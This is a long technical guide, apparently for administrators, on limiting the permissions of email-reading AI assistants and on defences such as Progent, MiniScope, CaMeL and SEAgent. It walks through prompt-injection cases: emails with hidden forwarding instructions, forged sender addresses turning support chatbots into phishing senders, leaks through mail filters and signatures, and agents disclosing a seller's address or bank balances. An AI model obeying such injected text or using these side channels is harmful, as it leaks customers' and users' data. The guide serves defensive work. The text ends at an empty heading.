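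A delegated permission is usually the better choice for an assistant that works for one person, but it can cover more than people expect. Mail.Read.Shared extends to mailboxes that colleagues have shared with the user, so if a salesperson once covered for her manager, her assistant may be able to read the manager's mail. The connector described in Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook* reduces the risk of confusion by requiring the request to name a shared mailbox and never falling back to the user's own.

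A connector can use a delegated permission when the user isn't present. Many connectors also request offline_access, which lets them renew their tokens without the user. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation of a connector for AI agents, explains that users would otherwise have to sign in again about every hour, which would interrupt the connector's background work. That is a fair reason, but offline access also lets an overnight job use a salesperson's authority after she has gone home.

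Some permissions can undo the effect of withholding Mail.Send. Microsoft warns that AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All lets an app grant itself additional privileges. Another permission lets an app respond to approval requests on the signed-in user's behalf. If the company used those requests to approve outgoing mail, an assistant with this permission might be able to approve its own message.

### Sending under other names

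An assistant without permission to send mail may still be able to send information through other tools, such as a calendar. The calendar connector in Unique's documentation needs write permission to create, update, cancel or respond to events. If the assistant creates an event with an outside guest, the guest normally receives an invitation with the event's title and description, either of which could contain a customer's prices. Many services also email people the text of comments that mention them in a shared document, and sharing a link to a file gives the recipient the whole file.

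Mailbox settings are easier to overlook because changes to them may not take effect until later. The scope gmail.settings.basic covers settings and filters, and a Gmail filter can forward matching mail to another address once the account has verified that address. Such a filter could keep forwarding new emails after the assistant's session has ended. On Microsoft 365, *Permissions*, a setup guide for a mail integration, lists MailboxSettings.ReadWrite as the permission for automatic replies, separately from Mail.Send. An assistant with that permission could set an automatic reply that goes to everyone who writes to the mailbox.

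Scribe, a service that manages companies' email signatures, installs them using Gmail's settings scopes and points out that these scopes do not let it read anyone's email. An assistant with the same access could add a sentence or a link to every message that staff send, without sending anything itself. A salesperson may check her draft carefully and still not notice the addition below her name.

Web requests can carry data out without any mail permission, as the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot showed. Tools that submit forms or search an outside site can also do this, because the agent chooses at least part of what the other server receives.

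Customer-service chatbots have a version of the problem that involves no stolen data. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher at Intigriti, earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws in such chatbots. Many of them offer to email the customer a transcript, and De Ceukelaire found that some did not properly check who was asking. He sent a message with a simple instruction and a forged "from" address, so that it seemed to come from a real customer. The chatbot then wrote a phishing email and sent it from the company's real support address to a person he had chosen. Whoever approved the transcript feature as a convenience for customers probably did not realize that it also allowed the chatbot to write to strangers.

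An assistant can also disclose information as part of a transaction. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that Meta's agent Muse, which the technology reviewer Matt Robb was using to sell a keyboard, accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had earlier chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, but he thought it would still ask him about offers. Meta said it would make the prompt clearer and that the agent had not breached any privacy controls. By Meta's account, Robb had unknowingly permitted Muse to share his address.

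These cases suggest that the administrator should judge a tool by who could learn something from what it does, rather than by its name. If anyone other than the user could learn something, immediately or later, she should decide whether to permit it in the same way she decides whether to permit "send mail".

### Why reading needs its own decision

Google applies stricter rules to apps that read mail than to apps that only send it. It classes the gmail.send permission as "sensitive" but gmail.readonly as "restricted", which brings a more demanding review. An app that stores restricted data on its servers must also pass a security assessment. Even gmail.metadata, which shows an email's headers and labels but not its body, is restricted. Although an app that can only send may embarrass the user, the ranking makes sense for privacy because an app that can read has access to years of her correspondence.

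Much of that correspondence belongs to other people. When OpenAI's ChatGPT gained a plugin for Apple's Messages app, Fortune (2026) reported the objection that the conversations also contain information about people other than the person who grants access. The plugin has a fail-safe default for the user, since it is off until she turns it on, but the friends in her group chats don't get that choice. Similarly, the example company's customers wrote to a sales team and may not expect an outside supplier's model to process their messages.

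Read access can also let an agent act. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox*, an article by a privacy vendor, describes Instinct as an agent that can finish a booking by fetching a one-time code from the user's Gmail. A website emails such a code to check that the person logging in controls the email address. If the agent can read the code and enter it, the site treats the agent as the user.

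Captain Compliance concludes that an agent able to fetch the code can also read everything else in the inbox. Many sites email password-reset links to the same inbox, so an agent that can read those emails and use a browser may be able to log in to accounts that nobody connected to it. Some of those accounts can send messages or spend money. A list of the agent's connectors would not show this access, because the agent gets the new credential from an email.

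The user may have wanted Instinct to fetch the code, but gmail.readonly also lets it read every other code in her mailbox. A company can reduce the risk by registering its accounts at an address that the assistant does not read, or by using an authenticator app instead of emailed codes. It can also have the connector remove messages that contain login codes and reset links before the model sees them, although the filter will miss some.

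Withdrawing permission to read a mailbox prevents further requests to the mail server but does not affect copies that the supplier already holds. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* relays reports from users that Instinct kept and summarised their emails after they had revoked its access. It also notes that Instinct's terms of service gave it a broad, perpetual licence to train AI models on users' material. Before connecting a mailbox, the administrator should find out how long the supplier keeps what its assistant reads.

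### Narrowing a permission in software

Where a service's permissions are too broad, the company can narrow them in the software between the model and the service. Veryfront's Outlook connector requests permission to read, write and send mail and to change calendars together, then marks each tool that creates, changes, sends or deletes something as needing write authority. Unique's connector requests permission to change calendars only if the customer has switched on its calendar features. Both designs can keep an assistant from changing calendars, but with Unique's, when those features are off, the Microsoft server also rejects any attempt because the credential lacks the permission. Leaving a permission out of the credential is better wherever the service allows it, and software can restrict the rest.

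The software can set limits at five points: the list of tools given to the model, each tool call, the call's arguments, the data the tool can reach, and the handoff of work to other agents.

The gmail.compose credential permits sending as well as drafting, so the company must rely mainly on the list of tools and the check on each call to prevent sending. It can give the credential to a small separate program whose only operation is "create draft". The assistant can ask this program for a draft but cannot access the credential. The list of tools omits "send mail", and the software refuses any call to a tool that is not on the list. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding at every call, for reading as well as writing, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. A programming error or a careless update might still let the program send mail, because its credential allows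 it. If the staff don't mind some copying, the company can avoid that risk by having the assistant show its suggested reply in its own window. A salesperson then pastes the text into Gmail, and no credential in the system needs permission to send.

Limits on arguments matter most for automations that have to send something. A recipient allowlist applies a fail-safe default by letting a tool deliver only to listed addresses or domains. The check has to cover every recipient, including those in the CC and BCC fields, and run after the model can no longer change them. Listing the domain of a public email provider would admit anyone with a free account there. An approved mailing list is also risky if its members include outsiders, because the tool checks only the list's own address.

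The tool can also set the content of a message in advance. An automation that confirms receipt of each order could use a standard text in which the software fills in the order number. The model then controls at most whether the confirmation is sent, and cannot put a contract into it. This wouldn't work for answering a complicated question, but a lot of routine business mail is as simple as an order confirmation.

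A reply tool that always writes back to the original sender does not protect against prompt injection by that sender. If a stranger's email contains the injected instruction, the tool will send the contract prices to that stranger. The tool should instead take the recipient's address from the company's customer records. If someone forged a customer's address, the reply would then go to the real customer, who might be puzzled but would not receive anyone else's information.

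That last claim holds only if the software also limits the data. An allowlist of all customers does not stop the assistant from sending one customer's prices to another. The search tool can prevent this by taking the customer's identity from the same record as the address and returning only the general price list and that customer's contracts and quotes. The model supplies the search terms but cannot choose the customer. For a stranger with no record, the search returns only the price list.

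Delegation, where one agent hands work or data to another, can also undermine separate permissions. Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-formed system, authority only shrinks as it passes from one agent to the next, and they warn that a sub-agent may have its own memory and credentials. The executive Shane Mac had two agents that he thought he had kept apart, one with read-only access to his bank accounts and the other linked to his company's Slack. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* reports that his account balances appeared in a team message on Slack after his agent confused chat groups with similar names. Read-only access to the bank protected his money, but it did not keep the balances private once they could reach an agent that was able to post.

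All of these limits can stay the same between requests, although some research systems also change them as a task proceeds. They need testing whenever someone updates the software. The test should call the tools with forbidden recipients and files without involving the model, because a model that happens to behave well would hide a missing check.

### A minimal permission set for the example company

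Suppose the example company uses Gmail, the sales mailbox is a separate account, and the sales staff want drafts to appear in that mailbox. The administrator could write the following permissions for the assistant.

| Permission | Reason |
|---|---|
| Sales mailbox: gmail.readonly, in the assistant's mail connector | The assistant has to read what customers wrote. Google's server will refuse to send or delete anything with this credential. |
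| Drafts: gmail.compose, only in the separate drafting program | Gmail has no narrower scope. The program offers "create draft" and nothing else, and this assistant alone may call it. |
| Recipient of a draft: the address in the customer's record, or blank if there is no record | Neither the model nor a forged email can choose the address. For a new enquirer, the salesperson fills it in. |
| General files: read-only access to the price lists | Almost every reply about prices needs them, and a leak would do little harm. |
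| Customer files: read-only access to the contracts and quotes of the customer in question | The assistant can check what the company promised this customer, and no email can make it fetch another customer's terms. |
| Personnel records and all other folders: no access | Replies to customers do not need them. This includes the folders that nobody remembers sharing. |
| Slack: no access | The staff use the assistant in its own window, so it has nothing to read or post there. |
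| Calendars, comments and file sharing: no access | Each can reach outsiders, and a salesperson can arrange a meeting or share a file herself. |
| Mailbox settings: no access | Filters, automatic replies and signatures can all pass on text after the session ends. |
| Web pages, outside images and code: no access | A web address can carry data out, and code might reach the stored credentials. |
| Other agents: no passing of work or data | Another agent may have the permission to send that this one lacks. |
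| Anything not listed above: no access | If a supplier adds a new tool, it stays off until the administrator decides otherwise. |

With this set of permissions, the assistant can no longer tell a manager which customers are behind on payments, because it would need access to all customers' accounts at once. The company could set up a second assistant for such questions, with access to the accounts but not to the sales mailbox. Strangers would then have no direct way to send it instructions, as long as nobody gives it text from that mailbox some other way.

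The drafting line is the weakest of the twelve because it depends on a program that holds more authority than it uses. On Microsoft 365, the administrator could replace gmail.compose with Mail.ReadWrite and leave out Mail.Send, so the server would block sending. The drafting program would still need care because its credential would now allow it to delete the sales team's mail.

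## Can authority be narrowed at each step of a task?

The administrator's permission set fits one job, answering customers, but most answers need only part of it. The assistant could fetch a contract while answering a question about delivery times, even though it doesn't need one. These unneeded permissions increase as the company gives the assistant more tasks. Suppose the administrator lets it send mail so that the sales staff don't have to send routine replies themselves. The assistant needs that permission for perhaps ten requests a day but holds it during all the others, including those where it reads strangers' emails.

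Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes this as the usual arrangement. Since 2025, researchers have published attempts to narrow an agent's authority while a task runs. Progent checks each tool call against rules written for that task. MiniScope works out the smallest set of OAuth scopes that the request needs. Plan-then-execute systems such as CaMeL fix the list of steps before the agent reads anything from outside. SEAgent labels tools and data and blocks forbidden flows between them.

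Two requests show how these designs differ. In the first, a salesperson asks the assistant to summarise the morning's emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the price list to an outside address. In the second, she asks it to send the price list to a new enquirer who wrote that morning, but a stranger has sent an email falsely claiming that the enquirer's address has changed. The price list is not very sensitive, but the same kind of attack could leak a contract.

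### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker's policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A rule might allow "read emails" only for the latest twenty, or "send mail" only to one address. The checker compares every call with the rules before the tool runs. If no rule matches, it blocks the call, as fail-safe defaults require, and returns the reason to the agent so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

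A language model writes a new policy for each task. It bases the first version only on the user's request and the list of tools, so nothing an outsider wrote can influence that version. But the first version is sometimes too narrow. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list requires the agent to read other emails and post a summary on Slack, but this becomes clear only after the agent opens the email. The model therefore proposes changes to the policy as results come in, and by then it may have read an attacker's text.

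In Progent, an agent's authority can only shrink unless an approver accepts an expansion. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy P′ allows no new calls, and the software adopts it automatically. Otherwise, P′ takes effect only if the approver, which can be a person or a fixed setting, accepts it. A solver, which is a program that settles such questions by logic, compares the policies, so a misled model cannot pass off an expansion as a narrowing.

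When the salesperson asks for a summary, the first policy should allow only reading. If the hidden instruction makes the agent call "send mail", no rule matches, so the checker blocks the call. If the instruction also causes the model to propose a rule that allows sending, the solver reports an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

The price-list request is harder because it doesn't include the enquirer's address. The first policy might allow sending to anyone. The model might then read the false correction and narrow the rule to the attacker's address. Since that change only removes permissions, the software would apply it without anyone's approval. The agent would have gained no authority, as the paper guarantees, but the price list would go to the attacker.

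A company can also set generic policies, fixed rules that apply to every task. If the generic policy doesn't mention a call, Shi and colleagues' algorithm passes it to the task's own policy, which can allow it. This is a weaker guarantee than the one they state, that the combined policy never allows more than the generic one. A company that wants none of its agents to send mail must therefore write a rule forbidding "send mail", and another whenever a supplier adds a new tool that can send. For such calls, the generic policy is a list of prohibitions and has the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in such lists.

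### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, replace the model that writes the policy with a calculation. From each service's public documentation, the software learns which operations each OAuth scope permits. The agent receives the user's request and submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to use. MiniScope then sets x(v) to 1 for each scope v that it selects and to 0 for the others, and minimises

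Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that the selected scopes cover every operation in the plan. The cost of a scope is based on the number of operations it permits. The user sees any scope that the agent does not already have and can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse it. The agent never holds the real credential. It attaches a session token to each call, and MiniScope checks the call against the approved scopes before forwarding it with the real credential.

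The calculation is useful because several scopes often permit the same operation, as is the case for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the scopes instead, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, while two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. The study also found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors whose developers had requested more permissions than the listed tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading but requested permissions for 50 operations, including changing and deleting emails, when 32 would have been enough.

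The smallest set of scopes is not necessarily the least harmful. If size is measured by counting operations, a scope that only permits sending can look smaller than one that permits thirty kinds of reading. Developers can use a different formula, but someone then has to decide how much worse sending is than reading. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that MiniScope's paper does not discuss whether the smallest set is unique. Two sets could tie for smallest even though only one of them permits sending.

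For the summary, the salesperson approves read access. If the hidden instruction then leads the agent to submit a new plan that includes sending, MiniScope prompts her to approve a sending scope. She didn't ask for anything to be sent, so she has good reason to refuse. In the paper's own example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent requests permission to send and delete together, so when the user refuses, the task ends without a reply.

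MiniScope does not protect the price-list request, because the salesperson has to approve sending and the software does not check the recipient. Zhu and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover attacks within an approved scope. Even an assistant that only drafts in Gmail is exposed, because the drafting scope also permits sending. A hidden instruction could make the assistant send the draft without asking for approval again.

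### Plan-then-execute and CaMeL: deciding before reading

In an ordinary agent, the model chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so every email it opens can change what it does next. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an alternative in which a planning model sees the user's request and writes the complete list of steps. A separate executor, which can be a smaller model or ordinary code, then carries out those steps, and the text it reads cannot add new ones.

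Another recommendation is that the software limit the executor's tools to those needed for the current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the executor has only the calculator during the first step. The plan thus acts as the policy, which the software enforces by controlling which tools are available.

The plan for a summary contains no sending step, so the hidden instruction cannot cause the price list to be forwarded. It can still distort the summary, for example by adding a false claim that the salesperson then believes. The plan for the price-list request does include sending. The executor looks up the enquirer's address, finds the false correction and, still following the plan, sends the list to the wrong address.

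CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models. One writes the plan from the user's request alone, and the other only processes text. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID to the message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but it granted access to the attacker.

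According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL also uses the user's request to work out how data should flow between steps. A rule that accepted IDs only from the owner's words would have stopped this attack, but it would also have blocked the honest request, because the owner had told the agent to take the ID from the message.

A fixed plan is also rigid, since nobody can plan the items on Alice's to-do list before opening her email. Del Rosario and colleagues allow replanning partway through, but a planner that has read an email can be influenced by what it says. They suggest having a person or a second model check the plan before it runs, which may catch a bad step.

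*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a looser arrangement for agents that write software. Before the agent sees any project files or tool output, the surrounding software turns a prediction of what the task needs into an upper limit on the agent's authority for the whole task. The agent can then choose its steps as it goes, within that limit, and pass some of its authority to sub-agents. This suits tasks where the kinds of action are predictable but their order is not, which is probably true of most office work.

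### SEAgent: labels and forbidden flows

SEAgent, the design that Ji and colleagues propose, uses mandatory access control, in which a central set of rules applies to every program and no program can override it. Each tool has labels for what it acts on; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its output is personal; and whether that output may contain unchecked text from outside. A model proposes the labels, and people correct them and write the rules.

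SEAgent records how information moves during each request. If the agent reads an email and then calls another tool, the record shows a path from the mailbox through the agent to that tool. SEAgent checks this path against its rules before each call. One rule blocks write or execute operations of moderate or high sensitivity after the agent has read unchecked outside content. Another blocks "send email" after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data.

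These rules stop the attack in both of the salesperson's requests if the administrator labels the mailbox as unchecked outside content and sending as at least moderately sensitive. They also stop the assistant from answering any email by sending one, so the genuine enquirer doesn't get the price list. The assistant can still write drafts if the administrator labels drafting as low-sensitivity, which brings the company back to roughly the permissions it started with. The administrator could relax the rule for approved recipients, because SEAgent's rules can also depend on a call's arguments.

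When no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, which is the opposite of Progent's default and of the 1975 principle. A harmful flow that nobody thought to forbid will therefore go through.

| Design | Who or what decides | What the software checks | Summary request | Price-list request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model writes the rules; an approver decides on expansions | The tool and arguments of every call | Stops the attack, if the approver refuses any sending rule | May send to the wrong address |
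| MiniScope | A solver selects scopes from the agent's plan; the user approves them | Whether an approved scope covers the call | Stops the attack, if the user refuses the extra scope | Sends to the wrong address |
| Plan-then-execute, including CaMeL | A model writes the plan before the agent reads outside text | Whether the tool belongs to the current step | Stops the attack | Can send to the wrong address |
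| SEAgent | People write the rules and correct the labels | The path of information that led to the call | Stops the attack | Stops the attack and the genuine email |

### What the tests found

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work (email, calendars and files). Some of the data that the agent's tools return contains instructions planted by an attacker. Researchers record how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attack succeeds. Both numbers are necessary because an agent that refused every request would be safe from attack but complete no tasks.

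| Test | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with it | Completion of legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Reported as maintained; shown only in charts |
| Progent, AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% | Reported as the same or marginally lower; shown only in charts |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% | Reported as comparable; shown only in charts |
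| SEAgent, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0% | Measured on a different benchmark: 72.97% without, 68.29% with |

Agent Security Bench is a similar test with ten agent scenarios. MiniScope's evaluation measured permissions, delays and requests for approval, but not attack success. The guide by Del Rosario and colleagues explains how to build plan-then-execute systems and does not compare attack rates.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, is a better guide to current systems. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the attacks unaided, and Progent stopped about nine in ten of the rest. Independent repetitions with 2026 models are hard to find, so it is unclear how much these defences add to the newest models. In the largest competition, some attacks succeeded against every 2026 model tested, which suggests that the defences would still help.

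Progent's main experiments accepted every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate is therefore weak evidence for the solver's guarantee, which depends on somebody being able to refuse. It does show that the model writing the rules rarely proposed harmful ones. When the first policy could not be updated, attacks still succeeded only 2.5% of the time, so nearly all of the improvement came from deciding what the task needed before the agent read any outside content. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

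The team excluded two travel attacks that steered the agent towards a particular hotel, on the grounds that even a person could not have told the planted information from genuine information. That is reasonable for a system that controls tool calls, but it means the 1.0% does not cover attacks that use planted information to influence a choice the agent is permitted to make.

SEAgent's 0% is harder to interpret because Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and no attacks. In the original version, where each task takes several turns of conversation, SEAgent lowered the share of correct tool calls by less than five points overall, but from 74.39% to 50% on tasks that needed two tools. In a version that merged each conversation into a single request, SEAgent did better than the unprotected agent on some tasks and worse on others, and wrongly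 blocked only two. Neither result shows how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks SEAgent would have blocked. Its main rule restricts acting on something one has just read, which office work often involves.

### When the policy itself is wrong

A model that writes security rules can be misled like any other model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's rules may be loosened by an update made after the agent has read hostile text. This criticism seems to concern an earlier version, and the solver now addresses much of it because a misled model can request more authority but cannot grant it. Shi and colleagues also tested attacks on the updates themselves, such as text telling the model to allow all tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even when every expansion was accepted.

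However, the solver cannot check whether the first policy was right. If the salesperson asks the assistant to "deal with this morning's emails", a model could reasonably conclude that the task includes sending. The OVERACT experiment showed that agents use far more tools than they need when requests are vague, and a model that writes rules from the same vague words will probably permit too much as well. MiniScope has a similar weakness. It calculates permissions exactly, but from a plan submitted by an agent that may have been misled, and the smallest set of permissions for a bad plan still lets the agent carry it out. The salesperson has to notice that the approval request includes something it shouldn't.

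Sending to the wrong recipient is harder to prevent because the task requires sending messages. Narrowing the list of tools cannot help, and narrowing the arguments helps only if the right address comes from a source the attacker cannot write to. For existing customers, the company's customer records can supply the address, as they do for drafts in the administrator's permission set. A new enquirer has no record, so the address can come only from the mailbox, which strangers can write to. The software could defeat this attack by taking the address from the header of the original enquiry and ignoring any later correction, though a person should still handle an enquirer who really has changed address.

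A series of calls can do harm even when each one was correctly authorized. An assistant may routinely look up one customer's quote, but if it looks up every customer's quote in an afternoon, that is probably theft or a serious malfunction. Surapani and colleagues list limits on the combined effect of many calls among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. A simple counter would catch the most obvious cases, such as an assistant that opens two hundred contracts in an hour. It is much harder to set a limit that catches a patient attacker without stopping a busy salesperson.

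### Agents that use a screen

All four designs assume that the name of an action shows what it does. This isn't true for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. The same "click" call can open an email or send one, depending on what is under the pointer. A rule that allows clicking therefore lets the agent send emails as well as open them, but forbidding clicks would make the agent useless.

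Shi and colleagues accept that Progent does not cover such agents, and suggest future policies might restrict clicks to certain applications or areas of the screen. But buttons move when a window changes size, and many mail programs also let a keyboard shortcut send the message. Zhu and colleagues think MiniScope could extend to these agents if someone could define a suitable permission hierarchy for them, but say the best way to limit them remains unclear.

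Until researchers find a better method, a company can set the limit in the account the agent uses. If the agent logs in as a user who isn't allowed to send mail, the mail server refuses the message whatever the agent clicks. This gives up narrowing authority for each task, but it doesn't rely on software to interpret the screen. If the service offers no such account, the company should prefer an agent with named tools for any work that involves a mailbox.

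### Refusals, approvals and risk

IsolateGPT, an older design that keeps each tool in a separate compartment, wrongly flagged 18.31% of the two-tool tasks in the merged API-Bank test. When a defence blocks legitimate work this often, staff will ask the administrator to switch it off, and she will have trouble justifying keeping it on.

Asking the user for confirmation avoids some wrong refusals but takes up her time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted the user for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A user who always chose "Always allow" had to answer only the first few prompts. After that, the agent held every permission it had needed, which is the broad, fixed set that MiniScope was supposed to replace.

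*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. If an assistant needed to send only one email on Monday but still has the permission on Friday, it has held authority it did not need, even if every check since then worked as designed. MiniScope's session permissions expire by default when the conversation ends, and an administrator could remove the "Always allow" option for any tool that sends messages.

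Risk-aware gating is meant to reduce the number of questions by matching each check to the harm an action could do. An assistant could read a public price list without asking, but would need approval to send a contract to an outside address. Zhu and colleagues describe OpenAI's coding agent Codex as working this way, running low-risk operations by itself and asking the user about high-risk ones such as network access. Progent can treat changes to its policy similarly, automatically accepting new rules for trusted local data and sending the rest to a person. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a company that reviewed every expansion would still face relatively few questions.

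*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that risk should also influence which tools an agent chooses when planning. In most current systems, the agent plans without information about privilege and discovers a limit only when the software refuses a call. If the agent could see that "create draft" carries less authority than "send mail", it might choose "create draft" without first being refused. This would save time and annoyance, but a preference inside the model is no more reliable than the administrator's written instruction, so the software still has to check each call.

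Risk ratings have to be based on more than the name of a tool, because "send mail" covers both sending a meeting time to a colleague and sending a contract to a stranger. For the example company, a workable rating would be based on the recipient and the source of the attached data, both of which the software can check. It should not rely on the agent's explanation of why the message is harmless, since an attacker may have supplied that explanation.

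### Choosing a design

Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and be open to challenge afterwards. They add that few documented deployments reliably do all three. A company choosing among the four designs should also compare how well they prevent attacks, how often they block legitimate work, how many questions users must answer, how much delay they add, and how well they fit its existing system for managing accounts and permissions.

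Attack prevention and false denials should be measured on the same tasks. Progent does this on AgentDojo, but SEAgent does not. The figures for user burden are not comparable, because Progent's 6% is a share of policy updates and MiniScope's 18% to 60% is a share of user requests. A company would learn more from a week's trial counting how often each salesperson had to answer a question.

The checks themselves add little delay. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to running time, and SEAgent's rule checks took less than a hundredth of a second in tests with several agents. Extra calls to a model add more delay. SEAgent's component for carrying information between turns raised the average time for single-tool tasks on API-Bank from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds. Progent also calls a model to write and update its rules, so its delay depends on how fast that model is.

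MiniScope fits existing permission systems best because it works with the OAuth scopes that services already issue. Progent and SEAgent have their own rule languages, which somebody must keep consistent with the company's other permissions. Plan-then-execute helps with audits because the plan is a readable record of what the agent was supposed to do. The other designs can produce good records too, if the company stores the policy in force at each call and the name of whoever approved it.

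*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but do not authorize each call by default. A company therefore should not assume that its agent software narrows authority at each step. Developers can add Progent as a library inside the agent, or users can run it as a separate program between the agent and its tools. The separate program is easier to install but does not cover tools built into the agent, so a company that chooses it must first check whether any of those tools can send messages.

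The administrator can combine a fixed set of permissions with one that changes with the task. Noyan does this with an upper limit for each role, a classifier that selects what the current task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations. At the example company, the upper limit would be the permission set the administrator already has, and the task would determine which part of it the assistant can use. A question about delivery times would not give the assistant access to contracts. If the credential still lacks permission to send, a classifier mistake could expose a file to the assistant but could not let it send the file to a stranger.

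If the company lets the assistant send routine replies, narrowing its authority by task becomes much more valuable. Before the assistant opens any email, the software should decide from the salesperson's request alone whether the task includes sending. It should take the recipient from the customer's record. When the salesperson asks for a summary, the assistant then can't send anything, whatever the morning's emails contain. A price list for a new enquirer can wait in the drafts folder until a salesperson has checked the address.

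## What should happen when approval is missing or a check fails?

If no salesperson looks at that draft, the message isn't approved and doesn't go out, as a fail-safe default requires. The price list stays in the folder and the enquirer hears nothing. Permission can be missing for other reasons too, and somebody has to decide in advance what the software does in each case. Engineers say that a system fails closed if it refuses when it can't get an answer, and fails open if it goes ahead anyway.

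| What has gone wrong | Safe outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers a request for approval | The action doesn't happen; the request expires or the message stays a draft | Messages go out late or never |
| The service that checks permissions is down | The software refuses every action that needs the check | One fault stops every automation that sends |
| The agent calls a tool that nobody has reviewed | The software refuses the call | New features don't work until the administrator has looked at them |
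| A tool has no risk label | The software treats it as risky | Harmless tools trigger needless prompts |
| A credential has expired | The service rejects the call and the agent stops | Overnight jobs fail until somebody signs in again |
| One rule allows an action and another requires approval | The stricter rule applies | A broad rule cancels a sensible exception |

### Unanswered requests in Grok Bot

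Grok Bot, an assistant from the company xAI, works through connected apps and a computer in the cloud. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, updated in November 2026, a component called Auto Review checks each action before the Bot takes it, and most actions then run. If an action needs the user's approval, the Bot shows her a card with the proposed action and its inputs, and she can allow it once, always allow it or deny it. After a denial, the Bot won't try that action again until she sends another message.

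If she doesn't answer, the outcome depends on how the work began. A card from her own request in a chat has no time limit, but it closes if she sends a new message instead. A card from a routine, an incoming message or other background work expires after 30 minutes, and the Bot doesn't take the action. The difference is reasonable, because someone in a chat remembers what she asked for, while a card from a routine may reach her after a colleague has dealt with the matter. But 30 minutes is short for a company whose staff go home at six, because most of the cards from a night routine will have expired by morning.

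If a routine or an incoming message leads the Bot to write an email from its own address, the email waits as a draft until the user presses Send. Forwards always wait for the user's approval, and so do emails with an attachment that Auto Review can't fully read. For a sales team, a draft is better than an expiring card because it is still there the next morning, although a quote written on Friday evening may have the wrong price by Monday. These rules cover only the Bot's own address, so an email that a routine sends from a salesperson's connected Gmail account presumably gets the ordinary review and may go out without a card.

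### Conflicting rules and the off switch

Users can give Auto Review rules in plain words, such as "Ask first before sending any external email." Each rule either allows an action automatically or makes the Bot ask. If both kinds match, "Ask first wins", and an allow rule has effect only if Auto Review finds no other reason to stop. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a checker for tool calls that likewise applies the strictest matching rule. The order of the rules therefore doesn't matter, and adding a new permission can't accidentally cancel an old restriction.

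It also makes exceptions awkward. Suppose the example company's administrator requires approval for all external email and later adds a rule that allows order confirmations. The Bot will still ask for approval of every confirmation, so she has to rewrite the first rule to exclude them. Since the rules are in plain words, a model presumably has to judge which emails are confirmations.

Auto Review is on by default. If a user turns it off, the Bot runs actions without checking them first, and the user's saved rules have no effect. Someone who turns it off to avoid approval cards about calendar entries therefore also disables any rule about external email. Large customers can lock Auto Review on and add team rules that members can only tighten, but according to xAI's *Grok Bot security*, the team rules stop applying if an administrator later turns enforcement off. The network settings have a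 similar gap, because Bots' computers can reach any destination if the team hasn't set a policy.

When a check is removed, an assistant should no longer be able to do what the check governed. Here the assistant can still do it, because the check was added on top of authority the Bot already had. If the Bot's credential didn't permit sending, the mail server would refuse its messages whether the check was on or off. xAI describes Auto Review as a model, acknowledges that it doesn't review every side effect, and advises that it "should complement, not replace, least privilege".

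### Unknown tools and missing labels

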